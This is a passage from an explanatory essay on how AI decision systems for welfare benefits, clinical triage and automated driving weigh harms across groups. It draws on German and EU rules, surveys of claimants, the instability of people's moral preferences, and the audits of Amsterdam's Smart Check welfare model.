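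These rules are clear about a rare kind of crash but less clear about ordinary driving. A car passing a cyclist on a narrow road may have to choose between giving the cyclist more room and keeping further from oncoming traffic. A cyclist is more likely to die in a collision than someone inside a car, and a car that allows for this is estimating harm, not valuing the cyclist's life more highly. But an elderly pedestrian is also more likely to die than a young one, and a car that allowed for that would be using age. It is unsettled when an estimate of harm becomes a forbidden weight.

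A 2022 German law set a comparable rule for hospitals. When there were too few intensive care beds during an epidemic, doctors had to allocate them based only on patients' current, short-term chances of survival. In a decision published in November 2025, the Federal Constitutional Court struck down the law because the federal parliament had no power to pass it, which left the matter to the states.

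The table shows how these rules and the case law on group averages apply to three uses as of December 2026. Much of it is inference, because courts have rarely ruled on an AI system's valuations.

| Use | Pooled rate | Separate rate for each group | Equity weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit decisions | Allowed. An unjustified gap between ethnic groups can still be unlawful in the EU, but US agencies rarely pursue one. | Very probably barred by race or sex. Income is generally allowed in the US and less settled in the EU. | Income weights are probably allowed if the law on the benefit permits them. Weights by race are very probably barred. |
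| Clinical triage | Allowed, unless the tool screens out disabled patients without assessing them individually. | Very probably barred by race, and barred in US federally funded care if it devalues disabled patients' lives. Age is unsettled. | Unsettled for income. Weights by race are very probably barred. |
| Automated driving | Allowed. In Germany and under EU approval rules, lives must count equally when the car can't avoid endangering one or another. | Barred in those cases in Germany and under EU approval rules. Unsettled for ordinary driving and in the US. | Probably barred in those cases, since income is a personal feature. Otherwise unsettled. |

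## How can the approaches be combined and checked?

An operator can combine the three approaches instead of applying one to everything. It can guarantee everyone a minimum and let people choose more, vary its rate by need, compensate people whom a pooled rate hurts, or give more say to those who bear the harm. Each design has a weakness, so operators need to check what their systems do in practice. The obvious checks can miss a lot, as Amsterdam found when it tried to build a fair welfare AI.

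### Four combined designs

A uniform minimum with individual choice above it works best when the first part of the protection is cheap. Suppose the $9 safety measure has two parts that each remove half the risk, and the first costs $2 and the second $7. People in the poorer group value each part at $3, and people in the richer group value each at $9. If the operator includes the first part for everyone and sells the second as an option, each poorer person gains $1, while each richer person buys both parts and gains $9. Making everyone buy both parts would leave each poorer person $3 worse off. But if the first part cost $4, even the minimum would leave poorer people worse off unless somebody else paid for it. The design also leaves richer people safer than poorer people, and it can't work for protection that people share, such as clean air.

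Another option is to vary the rate by type of risk or by need. A benefits agency could give a claim extra checks whenever a wrongful refusal would leave someone homeless, whatever group they belong to. There is some evidence that people accept this kind of rule. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 Americans about which patients should get a donated kidney. Almost all said that race, gender, religion and sexual orientation should not count, and eight wanted to give priority to urgent cases. The weakness is that need and identity overlap. One participant was wary of counting obesity against a patient because it can result from poverty. People may also have to prove their need, which takes time and intrudes on their privacy.

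A third design keeps the pooled rate and compensates the groups it burdens. A company can charge poorer customers less, and a benefits agency could pay a fixed sum to everyone it wrongly refused. But compensation reaches only the people the operator can identify, and when a claimant gives up after a wrongful refusal, the refusal is never recorded as a mistake.

Finally, the operator can give more say to the people who bear the harm, by giving their survey answers more weight or by letting a panel of them block a setting. This makes sense when outsiders misjudge what the affected people want, as non-claimants did in the survey by Dong and colleagues. It works less well when other people pay. Claimants have good reason to weigh delays against wrongful refusals carefully, but less reason to limit what taxpayers spend on extra staff.

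### One benefits system, three ways to run it

Suppose an agency's staff take eight weeks to decide a claim and wrongly refuse 300 of every 1,000 eligible claimants. Dong and colleagues gave these baseline figures to participants in their experiment with pairs of AI systems. The AI's figures are invented:

| Who decides | Wait | Wrongful refusals per 1,000 eligible claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 8 weeks | 300 |
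| AI, careful setting | 6 weeks | 313 |
| AI, fast setting | 4 weeks | 330 |

Per 1,000 claimants, the fast setting saves 2,000 weeks of waiting compared with the careful one and adds 17 wrongful refusals, or about 118 weeks saved per additional wrongful refusal.

In that experiment, non-claimants would tolerate about 0.3 per cent more errors for each 1 per cent cut in the wait, and claimants about 0.2 per cent. If a fifth of the public claim benefits, the average is 0.28 per cent, so the public would accept one more wrongful refusal to save 95 weeks of waiting. The agency would choose the fast setting if it used this average. Claimants want 133 weeks saved per wrongful refusal, so a system that followed their preferences would use the careful setting.

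Extra say for claimants has to be large to change this result. If their answers got half the weight instead of a fifth, the rate would be 107 weeks and the fast setting would still win. They would need nearly three quarters of the weight. (The published rates are rounded, and the claimants' true figure could be as low as 107 weeks, in which case they would choose the fast setting too. An agency would need more precise numbers before it relied on this comparison.)

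The agency also has a practical reason to care about errors. In the British study, the less people liked a given combination of speed and accuracy, the more they expected it to reduce their trust in the government. Accuracy was more strongly linked to trust than speed was.

The third possibility is to let each claimant choose between the fast AI and the slower staff. The AI saves four weeks but adds 3 percentage points to the risk of a wrongful refusal, which is also 133 weeks saved per extra wrongful refusal. The average claimant would therefore be indifferent on speed and errors alone, though some would prefer staff because they are generally wary of AI. If half choose each route, the average wait is six weeks and there are 315 wrongful refusals per 1,000, almost the same as with the careful setting for everyone. The advantage of choice is that people who care most about speed get a quick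 decision, while people who most fear a refusal get a more accurate one.

### People who cannot wait

That advantage is smaller for people who have no real choice. Someone who faces eviction in five weeks can't wait eight weeks for a decision, however accurate it is, so they have to accept the AI's higher risk of refusal. Suppose 70 per cent of claimants without savings choose the AI, compared with 30 per cent of those with savings. The wrongful refusal rate would be 32.1 per cent for the first group and 30.9 per cent for the second, even though a refusal does more damage to people without savings.

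A refusal can also mean a much longer wait than the one the claimant was trying to avoid. According to GAO's *Social Security Disability* (2020), most Americans who appeal against a refusal of disability benefits wait more than a year for a final decision. Between 2008 and 2019, 109,725 applicants died before they got one, and between 2014 and 2019, about 48,000 filed for bankruptcy while waiting. These figures show that an appeal is little help to someone who needs money this month, though they don't measure the harm done by delay, because many of these people were already seriously ill or in debt.

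The agency could pay people while they wait, although the form of payment matters. New claimants of Universal Credit in Britain wait five weeks for their first payment and can ask for an interest-free advance. The Institute for Fiscal Studies found that 44 per cent don't ask for one, according to GB News' *Universal Credit 'difficulties' for millions as Britons left waiting for payments*. Some don't know about advances and others are afraid of debt. Their fear is understandable, since the government recovers advances from later payments, as *Universal Credit deductions statistics June 2025 to May 2026* explains. The Resolution Foundation, a British think tank, has suggested explaining advances better, backdating some late claims by up to a month, and giving grants to people in crisis without savings, as Northern Ireland does. It estimated that all three would cost about £500 million a year.

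A grant covering the extra four weeks would let more people use the slower route. The agency could also move urgent claims to the front of the staff queue, which combines individual choice with variation by need. Or it could copy the American system for survivors' benefits and let the AI grant claims but leave every refusal to staff. People with complicated claims would still wait the longest.

### Who should set the values?

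The deployer knows the most about its system, but it may also save money by accepting more errors. A regulator can set one rate for many deployers and defend it in public, but it is slower and knows less about each system. A representative survey can reach thousands of people cheaply, though most of them will never use the system, and they answer without hearing anyone else's reasons. Experts may overlook everyday consequences, which is one reason *ECHO* (Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali, 2025) also collects judgments of harm from lay people.

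A panel of affected people has direct experience of the harm, but it may have little power. In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for investigation. Investigators can demand bank statements or visit homes, and payments may be late during an investigation. The city consulted its Participation Council, made up of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the council stopped taking part after three meetings and told the city in March 2022 to end the project. It argued that using the algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

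The city dropped some variables, including age, and continued the project. An account on openresearch.amsterdam says that citizen participation was crucial, but the panel influenced only the details. The alderman in charge stopped the project only in November 2023, after a live pilot. One member of the city council said that councillors, too, had been informed rather than asked.

Smart Check's project manager doubted that the Participation Council would ever have approved the model, and he may have been right. A panel asked how a system should trade off errors may reply that the system shouldn't exist, which limits how much a panel can help an operator that only wants a number. The operator should want to hear that reply before it spends several years and about €500,000, as Amsterdam did.

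In a citizens' assembly, randomly selected members of the public hear evidence and discuss it before making recommendations. The organisers can invite more claimants than a random draw would produce, so that claimants aren't a small minority in every discussion. But an assembly is expensive, and whoever picks the speakers can influence the result. An assembly also can't bind an agency unless a government gives it the authority to do so.

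### Do people give the same answer twice?

The kidney interviews suggest that many people partly work out their rate as they go, whereas each of these methods assumes they already have one to report. Participants imagined sitting on a hospital committee and explained how they would choose between pairs of patients. Four of the 20 changed their minds about what mattered while explaining their choices, and six were unsure of their judgments. One had said that a patient's ability to work shouldn't count, then decided that it was a sign of quality of life.

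Most participants liked the idea of giving each consideration a weight, but those who tried could only say which weights were larger. Some also treated a patient with one dependant the same as a patient with two, so no constant exchange rate would describe their views. A survey may therefore produce a rate that is more precise than the opinions behind it. The interviews show that reflection can change people's answers, but not that it improves them, and participants spoke with one researcher rather than deliberating in a group. Seventeen participants wanted hospitals to use AI cautiously.

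People also change their answers without any discussion. In two studies reported in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked participants about the same kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. On cases that divided the group, participants departed from their own usual answer about 10 to 18 per cent of the time. On easy cases in the larger study, which had 82 people, they did so no more than 1 per cent of the time. Misclicks are unlikely to explain the changes, because the larger study asked people to confirm each choice and they went back less than 2 per cent of the time. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, found a similar range, 6 to 20 per cent, among 404 people.

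Unstable answers are a fairly small problem for a population-wide setting. Suppose 70 per cent of people usually favour one patient, and everyone departs from their usual answer 15 per cent of the time. A survey would then find 64 per cent support, which understates the majority but doesn't reverse it. Instability matters more when each person chooses for themselves, because a claimant who finds the choice difficult might choose differently the next day. An agency that offers a choice should let people switch until work on their claim begins.

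Answers that shift in one direction are harder to handle. In the study of 404 people, some participants relied on fewer facts about the patients in later sessions. They may have been tired, which would make their earlier answers the better guide, or they may have worked out what they cared about, which would favor the later ones. Researchers can't tell which from the choices alone, so they would have to ask participants for their reasons.

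### Change only the group attribute

An auditor can submit the same case twice, changing only the applicant's sex or nationality, and compare the decisions. The decisions should match if the system uses a pooled rate. This test is a good way to find a group-specific rate that nobody meant to include.

It can't detect proxies, however. The 15 facts Smart Check used about each applicant did not include nationality or gender, so changing either would have made no difference. Yet the first version was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. An auditor can also change names, addresses or other clues, but it's hard to know which clues matter, and changing one at a time can produce unrealistic applicants.

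### Report gains and losses by group

Comparing real outcomes does detect proxies, but the result depends on the measure. The news organisation Lighthouse Reports got the city to run tests on the model, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the first version:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
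| Applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Applicants with nothing to investigate who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows suggest that the model treated non-Dutch applicants worse, and the last suggests the opposite. The measures conflict because about 60 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants in these data warranted investigation, compared with 47 per cent of the Dutch applicants. In such cases, narrowing one gap tends to widen another. Amsterdam chose to equalise the measure in the second row, reasoning that an unjustified investigation harms people.

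The city then retrained the model, weighting past cases differently by nationality, and the gap between Western and non-Western applicants nearly disappeared in tests. The City of Amsterdam listed equal treatment among the model's advantages in a public register of algorithms. But the pilot showed that tests before launch can't replace tests on live cases. Across nearly 1,600 applications, the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others, and 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

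A report by group also misses any group that nobody thought to include. In Amsterdam, retraining widened the gap between full-time parents and other people, and the city had not checked whether applicants had children. A gap alone also doesn't show that a system should be dropped, because the alternative may have one too. Amsterdam's caseworkers were also more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, and the city went back to relying on caseworkers when it ended the project.

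A chatbot's failure rate is not much use without knowing how often the situation comes up. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the two. In their data, Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, failed to refuse 2.2 per cent of test requests about self-harm and 15.2 per cent of those for sexual content. Requests for sexual content were also about 120 times as common in real use, so failures on them would be roughly 800 times as frequent as failures on self-harm requests. This comparison still leaves out how much harm each failure does, and to whom.

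### Publish the implied ratio between groups

An operator can work out the rate at which its system trades one harm against another for each group, and publish the ratio between those rates. Suppose software refuses a claim when the estimated chance that the person is ineligible is at least 80 per cent. That threshold implies that one wrongful refusal is as bad as four mistaken payments (0.8 ÷ 0.2). A threshold of 75 per cent for another group implies that one wrongful refusal is as bad as three. Relative to a mistaken payment, a wrongful refusal therefore has a third more weight in the first group than in the second.

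The published ratio is accurate only if the software's probabilities are. Suppose both groups have a threshold of 80 per cent, but the software overestimates ineligibility in the second group, so that a score of 80 per cent there corresponds to a true probability of 75 per cent. The official ratio is then 1, but the true ratio is four to three. The ratio also depends on the unit, since a uniform VSL gives a ratio of 1 in dollars but not relative to what each group would pay. Nor does a ratio of 1 show that the shared rate is a good one.

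### Rerun the decision under each approach

The last check is to keep the evidence the same, change the valuation and see whether the decision changes. In the benefits example, the fast setting saves 118 weeks per wrongful refusal. For the third row, suppose that the people it wrongly refuses have half the income of those whose wait it shortens, and that the agency uses the 2023 American formula for equity weights:

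| Valuation | Weeks that justify one wrongful refusal | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Whole public | 95 | Fast |
| Claimants only | 133 | Careful |
| Whole public, with equity weights | 251 | Careful |

The operator should flag this decision, and someone with the authority to make it should record the reason for it. If the fast setting saved 300 weeks per refusal, it would be the better choice under all three valuations, and the agency could use it without settling whose rate is right.

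Rerunning the decision doesn't reveal mistakes in the evidence. If the fast setting really refuses 350 eligible claimants per 1,000 instead of 330, it saves only 54 weeks per refusal, and all three valuations favour the careful setting. The agency would be debating values when the problem was a wrong count. To find such a mistake, the agency would need staff to decide a random sample of claims again, including refusals that nobody appealed. The check also compares only the listed options, which excludes alternatives such as letting the AI grant claims and leaving the refusals to people.
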